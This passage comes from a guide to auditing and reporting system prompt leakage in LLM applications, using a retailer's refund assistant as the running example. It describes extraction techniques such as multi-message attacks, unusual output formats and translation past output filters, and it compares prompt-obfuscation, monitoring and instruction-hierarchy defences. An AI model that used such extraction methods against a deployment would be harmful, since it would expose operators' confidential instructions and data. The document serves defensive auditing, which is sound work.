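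A reply that correctly applies the retailer's refund rule also depends on the system prompt, so it can look like a leak. If PromptKeeper replaces it, the customer gets an answer from a model that wasn't given the rule. PromptKeeper also needs probabilities for every token, which many commercial models don't provide.

### Prompts that nobody can read

Developers can also replace the text of the system prompt with trained vectors. Methods such as PromptObfuscation and SysVec train these vectors until the model behaves roughly as it did with the original text. The developer then removes that text from the context window, so the model no longer has it to copy. On LeakBench, these two methods had leakage scores between 1.1 and 2.0, close to the minimum, but scored only 4.0 to 5.3 for usefulness.

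The vectors reproduce behaviour that appeared in the training examples, so a rule that rarely applied in those examples may get lost. Yang and colleagues tried PromptObfuscation on three working agents. It preserved the behaviour of an agent with a simple persona but damaged the behaviour of one with many complex rules, so it would be a poor choice for an assistant that handles refunds.

Yang and colleagues' own defence, AREA, keeps the prompt readable and adds a short trained sequence after the instruction against disclosure, to draw the model's attention back to that instruction. It scored 1.4 to 2.1 for leakage and 6.3 to 7.1 for usefulness. Training took about nine minutes per prompt on a high-end processor, but requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model usually lacks.

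The researchers also attacked AREA with queries designed around its mechanism, which extracted very little. A stronger attack chose its best queries by comparing replies with the real prompt, which an outsider couldn't do. After 90 rounds, it raised similarity to about 0.67, mostly through paraphrases.

### Watching a series of messages

An attacker can spread an extraction over many messages that each look harmless. AdvGuard, which Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, introduced in October 2026, looks for connections between them:

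1. A classifier scores each message for signs of extraction and can block it immediately.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough.
3. It adds up the similarities in each group of linked messages and uses a statistical test to pick out groups with unusually high totals.
4. A small neural network examines the pattern of links in those groups. If it classifies one as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

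The last two steps begin only once a group contains 30 messages, so an attacker who needs just one or two messages only has to get past the classifier. The classifier alone caught at least 95% of attack messages in one set of tests but 69% in another. AdvGuard added an average of 33 milliseconds per message.

Nayan and colleagues compared AdvGuard with other defences against two attack programs that use earlier replies to improve their next query. The table gives the range of results across both programs and four open models. The last column shows whether anyone in the studies discussed here designed an attack specifically to get past that defence.

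| Defence | Exact copies of the prompt | Similarity in meaning | Attack designed around it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73–95% | 0.81–0.99 | Not applicable |
| Instructions before and after the user's message | 22–93% | 0.64–0.99 | No |
| Output filter | 0–19% | 0.33–0.63 | Yes, using translation |
| PromptObfuscation | 0–4% | 0.09–0.30 | No |
| PromptKeeper | 0–1% | 0.01–0.22 | No |
| AdvGuard | 0–1% | 0.02–0.25 | No |

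AdvGuard did about as well as PromptKeeper without needing the system prompt, the replies or the model's probabilities. The attack programs could respond to its refusals but weren't designed to avoid its way of linking messages. Nayan and colleagues argue that paraphrasing more widely or spreading queries over several accounts would make extraction less efficient, but they didn't test this.

False alarms are the main drawback. AdvGuard flagged up to 3.4% of harmless messages, though often far fewer. In the main tests, one message in ten was an attack. Suppose instead that the retailer receives 10,000 messages, of which only ten are extraction attempts. Even if AdvGuard caught all ten, it could also flag about 340 ordinary messages, so only about 3% of its alarms would be genuine.

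### Training the model to resist

Model developers can strengthen the instruction hierarchy. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow it, and OpenAI later added a developer level between the system and user levels.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the hierarchy as a process of elimination in which the model starts with every possible reply and narrows the choice at each level, from the highest rank to the lowest. It ignores an instruction if no reply could satisfy both that instruction and the higher-ranking ones. An assistant can answer a customer in French on request and still keep the refund limit secret, as the system prompt requires. But if the customer asks for the limit, the assistant can't reveal it without breaking the system prompt, so it ignores the request.

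OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 Mini on IH-Challenge, published in March 2026. Each task contained a simple high-ranking rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checked whether the reply followed it. An attacking model wrote a conflicting message, tested it against the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revised it. Other tasks penalised unnecessary refusals, for example when the system prompt stated that a password wasn't confidential. Without those tasks, helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

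Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the models and offered bounties for success. The testers could refine their attacks, and made about 33 to 52 attempts per task on average:

| Version | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 7.1% | 0.2% |

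The tasks also included rules unrelated to secrets, so these aren't rates of prompt leakage. An attacking model that trained against the improved GPT-5 Mini kept getting better at making it break its rules, though more slowly when the monitor was on.

The training barely changed scores on science and mathematics tests, but GPT-5 Mini's win rate against an older OpenAI model, o1, in comparisons of chat answers fell from 71% to 66%. In tests with fixed attacks, extra safeguards helped less once the model was trained, and some reduced both its resistance and its general ability. The retailer therefore can't assume that each added safeguard makes its assistant safer. It can't retrain a rented model, but it can prefer one that resists extraction well in the retailer's own tests.

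### One check or many trials

The auditor can retest the removal of the password by capturing a complete request from the live server, including the tool schema, and searching it for the password. The auditor should also search any backup prompt that the server uses when something fails. The auditor then tries the old password on the database to confirm that it no longer works. The retailer should review the database's records for unfamiliar logins made while the password was exposed, since revoking it doesn't undo earlier theft.

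For the refund function, the auditor can call the function from a test account without going through the model. A $150 refund should go through, while refunds of $151 and $5,000 should go to staff. A request for another customer's order should fail. Each check needs to run only once, because the server applies the same rule every time.

To retest a filter or a new instruction, the auditor reruns the earlier 200 conversations under the same conditions, reports a confidence bound on the leak rate, and checks how many ordinary questions the assistant now refuses. Repeating only the original attack would be misleading, since prompts that withstood direct requests in Sahu and colleagues' tests often leaked in another format. The auditor should also try attacks designed to get past the new fix, such as asking for a translation when the filter matches English words.

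The trials have to suit the defence. Two hundred short conversations, each in a fresh session, would never reach AdvGuard's 30-message threshold, so the auditor also needs long sessions that mix extraction attempts with ordinary questions. To test a filter that blocks replies, the auditor should have the assistant repeat different refund limits and check whether the filter treats $150 differently.

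### Changes that reopen the finding

A later change can undo a fix or make its test results out of date:

| Change | What the auditor repeats |
|---|---|
| The provider updates the model, or the retailer switches to another | Repeated trials |
| Someone edits the system prompt or a tool description | Inspection for secrets, then repeated trials |
| The assistant gets a new tool or wider permissions | Direct calls from a test account |
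| The retailer adds documents to the store | A check that customers' searches can't retrieve staff documents |
| The retailer changes a filter or its threshold | Repeated trials, including ordinary questions |
| The chat starts to support another language or display images | Repeated trials that use the new feature |
| Researchers publish a new extraction technique | Trials with that technique |

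Even a small edit to the system prompt can matter, given how much rewording changed the results for Sahu and colleagues. If the retailer uses a defence fitted to one prompt, it also has to take new reference measurements for PromptKeeper or retrain AREA after each edit. But a model update can't bring back a password that the retailer has deleted and revoked, or change the server's refund limit.

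## What should the audit report state?

Most people who rely on an audit report weren't at the test. A manager at the retailer may read it to decide whether to keep the assistant online, and a new auditor may need it a year later to see what has changed. Both could work from the parameter and input in finding F-07 for the SQL injection in the order search, but for the refund limit they also need to know which model the auditor attacked, how hard the auditor tried, and what the server would do if the limit leaked again.

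*Assessment and Certification*, a chapter in an early draft of OWASP's verification standard for LLM applications, tells auditors to define the scope and its exclusions and to summarise the tests the application passed and failed. It also says they should keep screenshots, scripts and network logs so that others can replicate the issues. An auditor can describe the application and the test once, at the start of the report, and give each flaw its own entry.

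### Describing the application and the test

The front of the report should include an inventory of the hidden context. The retailer's might look like this:

| Item | Sensitivity | What limits the harm if customers read it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions on tone and topics | None | Nothing needs to |
| Refund rule | Confidential | Nothing, because only the model applies the limit |
| Schema of the order lookup | Low | The server checks who owns each order |
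| Help documents | None | Nothing needs to |
| Staff guide to refund fraud | Confidential | Nothing, so the document search has to keep it out of customers' conversations |
| Order records and saved notes | Personal data | Nothing, so the server has to fetch only the signed-in customer's data |

Without the inventory, a reader can't tell whether a leak matters. IMDA doesn't recommend any public benchmark for data leakage, because the sensitive data depends on what each application can access. The auditor should compile the inventory from a captured request and note any text in the request that the client can't explain.

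The auditor also needs to identify the exact versions tested. For the model, the auditor should record the provider's dated version and the sampling settings. For the system prompt and tool schemas, the auditor can give a version number and a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone edits the file. A later auditor can then check whether the prompt is still the same, even though the report doesn't reproduce it.

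The next entry covers the attacker's access and effort. It should record what kind of account the auditor used, whether they could read the real prompt while writing attacks, how many messages they sent, how many working days the test took, and whether the retailer switched off any limits for it. Results from single messages and from longer conversations should go on separate lines, because OWASP AI Exchange warns that resistance to single messages doesn't predict resistance over a whole session. OWASP AI Exchange also tells testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks in the test set, so an auditor shouldn't lower a rating because a technique seems obscure.

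The auditor then lists the routes out of the application that they watched, such as replies, browser traffic, tool calls and logs, and those they couldn't watch, which usually include the model provider.

The report should disclose other gaps just as openly. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to set minimum coverage in advance and regards an untested route into the document store as "a finding, not an assumption of safety". Giving every gap a severity rating would fill the report with guesses. A numbered list without ratings is more useful, provided it gives the reason for each gap and names someone at the client who will decide whether to close it.

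### Separate statements on the prompt and the data

The summary should contain one statement about system prompt exposure and another about data extraction, because either can happen without the other. The Quarkslab testers never obtained their client's system prompt, but they did obtain its internal documents. The retailer's test could end the opposite way:

> Customers can get the assistant to disclose the refund limit in its system prompt. The auditor obtained it in six of 200 conversations. The prompt contains no credentials. When checking for data extraction, the auditor found no customer data or staff documents in the replies, browser traffic or tool calls from the same 200 conversations. The server also refused all 12 direct requests for another account's orders. The auditor did not test how the model provider handles prompts.

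The report should state that the assistant leaked its prompt and whether anyone tested the order records, since the client can't infer the second from the first. If the auditor wrote only "the assistant leaks confidential information", the client might begin notifying customers about a breach that hadn't happened.

The data statement needs evidence from the system behind the chat interface. OWASP AI Exchange counts a document search as failing if it returns passages the user isn't allowed to see, even if the model doesn't use them. An auditor who checks only the replies can miss this fault until a later reply reveals the restricted text.

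### What goes into each finding

In the finding, the auditor should report the results as counts for each technique, with confidence limits, so a developer can see whether one technique caused most of the leaks. The auditor should also explain how they know the leaked text is genuine.

The audit report should state harm and frequency in separate fields. OWASP AI Exchange cautions against dismissing a high-impact outcome just because testers seldom saw it.

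For each recommended fix, the auditor should state whether it makes the leak harmless or only less likely. Without this information, a client choosing between two fixes will be tempted to pick the cheaper one and assume the problem is solved.

The residual risk field describes what an attacker could still do after the fixes and names the person who accepted that risk. SecureFlag recommends designing applications on the assumption that users can discover the hidden context, so even after a clean retest, this field should explain what would happen if that context leaked.

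The finding should end with a list of events that require a retest, since a fixed date may come too late. When the European standards body ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a specification for continuous checks on AI systems, it called traditional point-in-time audits "no longer sufficient" for systems that keep changing.

### A complete finding for the refund limit

In this example, the auditor tested a copy of the retailer's assistant in which the refund limit was $137 instead of $150. After the first test, the retailer added an instruction against disclosure but didn't change the payment system.

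| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and title | F-08, the assistant discloses the refund limit, and only the model enforces it |
| Class | LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure; CWE-862, missing authorisation, for the unchecked refunds |
| Hidden context affected | The refund rule, one sentence in the system prompt. The retailer considers it confidential. |
| Versions | Model version of 14 September 2026 at the live temperature setting. System prompt 31 in the first test and 32 in the retest. Hashes in appendix B. |
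| Attacker's access and effort | A signed-in customer using the chat window. Twenty techniques, ten new conversations each, up to eight messages per conversation, in English, French and Spanish. Three working days per test. |
| Routes watched | Replies, browser traffic, tool calls and application logs |
| First test, 9–11 November | The limit leaked in 6 of 200 conversations. All six used requests for an unusual output format, which worked in 6 of 10 conversations (95% interval 31–83%). The other 19 techniques had no successes in 190. |
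| What leaked, and verification | All six replies gave the $137 limit and the rule about passing larger refunds to staff. A copy of the assistant without the refund rule received the same ten format requests and never gave that figure. Two auditors read all 200 transcripts. |
| Harm | A dishonest customer could claim just under the limit, but could also find the limit by trying different amounts. The greater risk is an improper refund, because the payment system pays whatever the assistant approves. The assistant approved none of the 40 larger refunds the auditor requested in separate conversations. |
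| Severity | Medium. High if anyone obtains a large refund above the limit. Low once the server enforces the limit. |
| Fix that makes the leak harmless | Have the server check every refund against the limit and a monthly cap per customer, then delete the limit from the prompt. Not started. |
| Fix that makes the leak rarer | Add an explicit instruction against disclosure. The retailer did this on 16 November. |
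| Retest, 23–25 November | No leaks in 200 conversations with the same techniques. The 95% upper bound is 1.5% if the conversations were independent, and about 9% after allowing for repeated techniques. The format requests had no successes in 10, with an upper bound of 26%. The assistant wrongly refused 2 of 50 ordinary questions, the same as before. |
| Not tested | Attacks designed around the new instruction, conversations longer than eight messages, other languages, and the model provider's handling of prompts |
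| Status and residual risk | Open. The leak is probably rarer, but customers can still infer the limit, and nothing outside the model would stop a larger refund. The retailer's head of payments has accepted this risk until 15 January 2027. |
| Retest when | The model, system prompt, tools or languages change, or researchers publish a relevant technique. When the server check goes live, request refunds of $150 and $151 directly. |

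The finding stays open after a clean retest because the retailer fixed the less important half of the problem. The retest is also weaker evidence than "no leaks in 200" suggests, because only ten of those conversations used the technique that had worked. The rest repeated 19 techniques that had already failed. Sixty conversations using the successful technique without a leak would have lowered the upper bound on its leak rate from 26% to about 5%. An auditor planning a retest should keep the original 200 conversations for comparison and add repeats and variations of any technique that worked the first time.

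The report should be similarly cautious about the 40 refused refunds. Even if those conversations were independent, 40 refusals would be consistent with the assistant approving up to about 7% of such requests, so a customer who wanted $5,000 might get it by asking repeatedly.

### The same facts in the conventional format

An auditor could put the same test into the form used for the SQL injection. The right-hand column marks what the reader would lose.

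| Field | Entry | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and title | F-08, system prompt disclosure | What leaked. The title would be the same if the assistant had recited its greeting style. |
| Weakness class | CWE-200 | The missing check on refunds |
| Affected item | The chat page | The sentence in the prompt, and the versions of the prompt and model |
| Evidence | Screenshot of a reply giving the limit as $137 | The 194 conversations without a leak, the one technique behind all six successes, and the evidence that the model didn't invent the limit |
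| Severity | CVSS 3.1 score 4.3, medium | The risk of improper refunds, and what would raise or lower the rating |
| Root cause | The model follows a user's request to disclose its instructions. | The retailer's decision to let the model enforce the limit |
| Fix | Instruct the model not to disclose its instructions. | The server check, which would make the leak nearly harmless |
| Retest | The auditor repeated the request and the assistant refused. Resolved. | The upper bounds, the untested attacks, and the fact that customers can still infer the limit |

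A manager who read the middle column would close the finding, although the payment system would still pay any refund the assistant approved. The only statement in that column that may be false is "Resolved", and an auditor used to SQL injection would have good reason to write it.

OWASP's layout is flexible, so a careful auditor could add the missing facts to the description field of a conventional report, but they are easy to forget without dedicated fields. But 16 fields are too many for a harmless leak, such as one that reveals only the greeting style. In that case, the auditor can refer to the test conditions at the front of the report and add two or three sentences on what leaked and why it doesn't matter.

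### Statements to question

Some common statements in audit reports are too vague to check. The last column gives examples of what an auditor could write instead, if the test supported it.

| Statement | What the reader should ask | A version the reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| "The system prompt is secure." | Which attacks failed? | "The auditor tried 20 techniques ten times each, and no reply contained the refund limit. The prompt contains no credentials." |
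| "No injection found." | How many attempts, and through which inputs? | "The auditor typed 100 injections into the chat and planted 40 in help documents. None triggered an unrequested tool call. The auditor didn't test uploaded images." |
| "Severity: 4.3." | Which harm does the score cover? | "The score covers disclosure of the refund limit. It doesn't cover improper refunds, which the payment system would not block." |
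| "Attack success rate: 3%." | Three per cent of what? | "Six of 200 conversations leaked the limit. All six used one technique, which worked in six of ten conversations." |
| "The assistant revealed its system prompt." | How does the auditor know the text is genuine? | "The reply contained nine of the prompt's 12 sentences word for word and two that the model had invented." |
| "No customer data leaked." | Where did the auditor look? | "No canary from the second test account appeared in replies, browser traffic or tool calls. The auditor couldn't observe the model provider." |
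| "The provider doesn't store prompts." | Did anyone verify this? | "The retailer's account has Zero Data Retention switched on. The auditor saw the setting but couldn't check the provider's systems." |
| "Tested against the OWASP Top 10." | Which tests did the auditor run? | "The auditor ran AITG-APP-03 and AITG-APP-07 from OWASP's AI Testing Guide, but not its other 30 tests." |
| "Resolved." | What changed, and what can still happen? | "The retailer revoked the exposed password on 12 November. The database rejected it on 13 November. The auditor found no other credentials in the captured requests." |

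An alarming statement such as "The assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection" gives the client nothing to act on, because it is true of practically every LLM application. The auditor should describe what an injection achieved, such as sending an email to an outside address, or say that the injections only changed the wording of replies.

Precise statements don't have to be technical. For the retailer's managers, the auditor could summarise F-08 in two sentences: "Customers can sometimes get the assistant to reveal its refund limit. The payment system doesn't check that limit, so a customer who talks the assistant into a larger refund will receive the money."

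### Handling the extracted text

An audit report can leak what the auditor extracted. The client may email it to developers, managers and insurers, few of whom need a database password. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), which sets the rules for a UK penetration testing scheme, bans passwords, personal information and anything the customer considers sensitive from the report. It also bans testers from taking sensitive data off the customer's network unless the data will form part of the report.

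Canaries make this easier because they are made up. The auditor can print the $137 limit and the street name in full without revealing a real secret. For a real password, the report should contain a label such as "database password, tool description, system prompt 31" and no part of the password. A hash is safe for identifying a page-long prompt but not for hiding a short secret, because anyone could hash every whole-dollar amount up to $1,000 and find the one that matches the refund limit.

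Developers need the exact messages and replies to reproduce a leak. The auditor can put these in a separate encrypted file, with a list of people who may open it and a deletion date. The report can then describe the technique by type. Anyone who opens the file should treat its contents as untrusted, because a transcript may include hidden instructions that would affect an LLM asked to summarise it.

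Some findings are too urgent to leave for the report. If the assistant reveals a working password, the auditor should tell the client the same day so the client can revoke it. If a real customer's address appears, the auditor should stop collecting examples, note the time and order number, and notify the client, which may have a legal deadline for reporting the breach.

The auditor's own tools can cause another leak. Research cited in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) found that 69% of penetration testing providers already use AI. An auditor who uses an outside LLM to score transcripts or draft the findings gives the extracted text to another provider. The client should agree to this in advance, and the report should name the service.

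The NCSC standard requires testers to remove, as far as possible, anything they left on the customer's system after the test. Once the customer has confirmed receipt of the report, the testers must erase the test data or move it to a secure internal store for as long as the law requires. At the retailer, the leftovers include canaries in the document store and the second account's saved notes. Deleting a planted document may not be enough, so the auditor should also check the search index and any cache, as OWASP AI Exchange recommends for deleted documents.

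### What standards and the law require

Neither ETSI's baseline standard for AI security nor the EU AI Act prescribes a format for reporting prompt leakage. The UK's CHECK scheme specifies what a penetration testing report must contain, but its detailed test requirements are for infrastructure and web applications.

ETSI published its baseline requirements as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. The successor is a European Standard, EN 304 223, or ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies can follow it voluntarily, and buyers can write it into contracts. Several of its provisions would give an auditor material for the report:

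| Provision in EN 304 223 | Strength | Use in the audit report |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of assets and their connections | Requirement | Inventory of hidden context |
| Keep an audit trail that covers models, datasets and prompts | Requirement | Versions |
| Log changes to system prompts | Recommendation | Versions and retest events |
| Test the system before deployment | Requirement | Test results |
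| Use independent security testers with relevant skills | Recommendation | Names and qualifications of the testers |
| Pass on information about threats that the developer can't resolve | Requirement | Residual risk |
| Test again after major updates | Recommendation | Retest events |

ETSI also recommends checking that outputs don't let users reverse engineer non-public aspects of the model or its training data. A system prompt belongs to the application rather than the model, so this provision may not cover prompt leakage.

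The provision on unresolved threats is awkward for leaks because it requires the company operating the system to inform its users and recommends describing the risks in detail. The retailer could reasonably warn customers not to type card numbers into the chat, but explaining in detail how to extract the refund limit would help dishonest customers. The auditor can suggest wording for customers that leaves out the extraction method.

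Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This includes, where appropriate, measures against attacks on confidentiality, but the article doesn't mention system prompts. The Act's documentation rules for high-risk systems require dated and signed test reports but don't list the fields a security finding should contain.

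These obligations don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to Cooley, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

The retailer's assistant probably isn't high-risk. Euronews (2025) lists analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications among high-risk uses. If the retailer built a second assistant to screen job applicants, Article 15 would probably apply to it from December 2027.

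NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* describes the UK scheme under which NCSC-approved companies test public sector systems and critical national infrastructure. Version 1.1 of the scheme's standard, from November 2024, requires a severity rating, the affected hosts and a solution for each vulnerability. Prompt leakage has no complete solution while the text has to be in the prompt. But the standard also calls for alternative recommendations when the customer can't implement the full solution within a reasonable time, and for explanations of scope, sampling and restrictions. An auditor could therefore add the LLM fields to a CHECK report without breaking the scheme's rules.

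In August 2026, CREST, a non-profit that accredits security firms, launched its Security Testing of AI accreditation, which gives buyers a way to check the testing companies themselves. Tarre reports that CREST assesses a provider's expertise, methods, quality controls and the evidence behind its conclusions. The scope covers the whole application, including system instructions, document retrieval, memory and tools. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, applicants must already hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. The accreditation is evidence that a firm can do the work, but it doesn't certify any application the firm has tested.

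A month earlier, CREST had opened applications for a different accreditation, which covers firms that use AI to deliver their services. Simpson (2026) announced it on 28 July. A firm could hold that accreditation without showing that it can test an LLM application, so a client should ask which of the two accreditations the firm has.

Public buyers in the UK have little more guidance. A parliamentary question in May 2026 was about whether the government had assessed the use of independent security assurance and red-team testing requirements in public procurement of AI. The minister Ian Murray replied on 11 June by pointing to EN 304 223 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That standard recommends independent testers but does not require them, and it has no report template, so a client who wants counts by technique, a list of untested routes, or separate statements on the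 prompt and the data should put them in the contract before the test begins.
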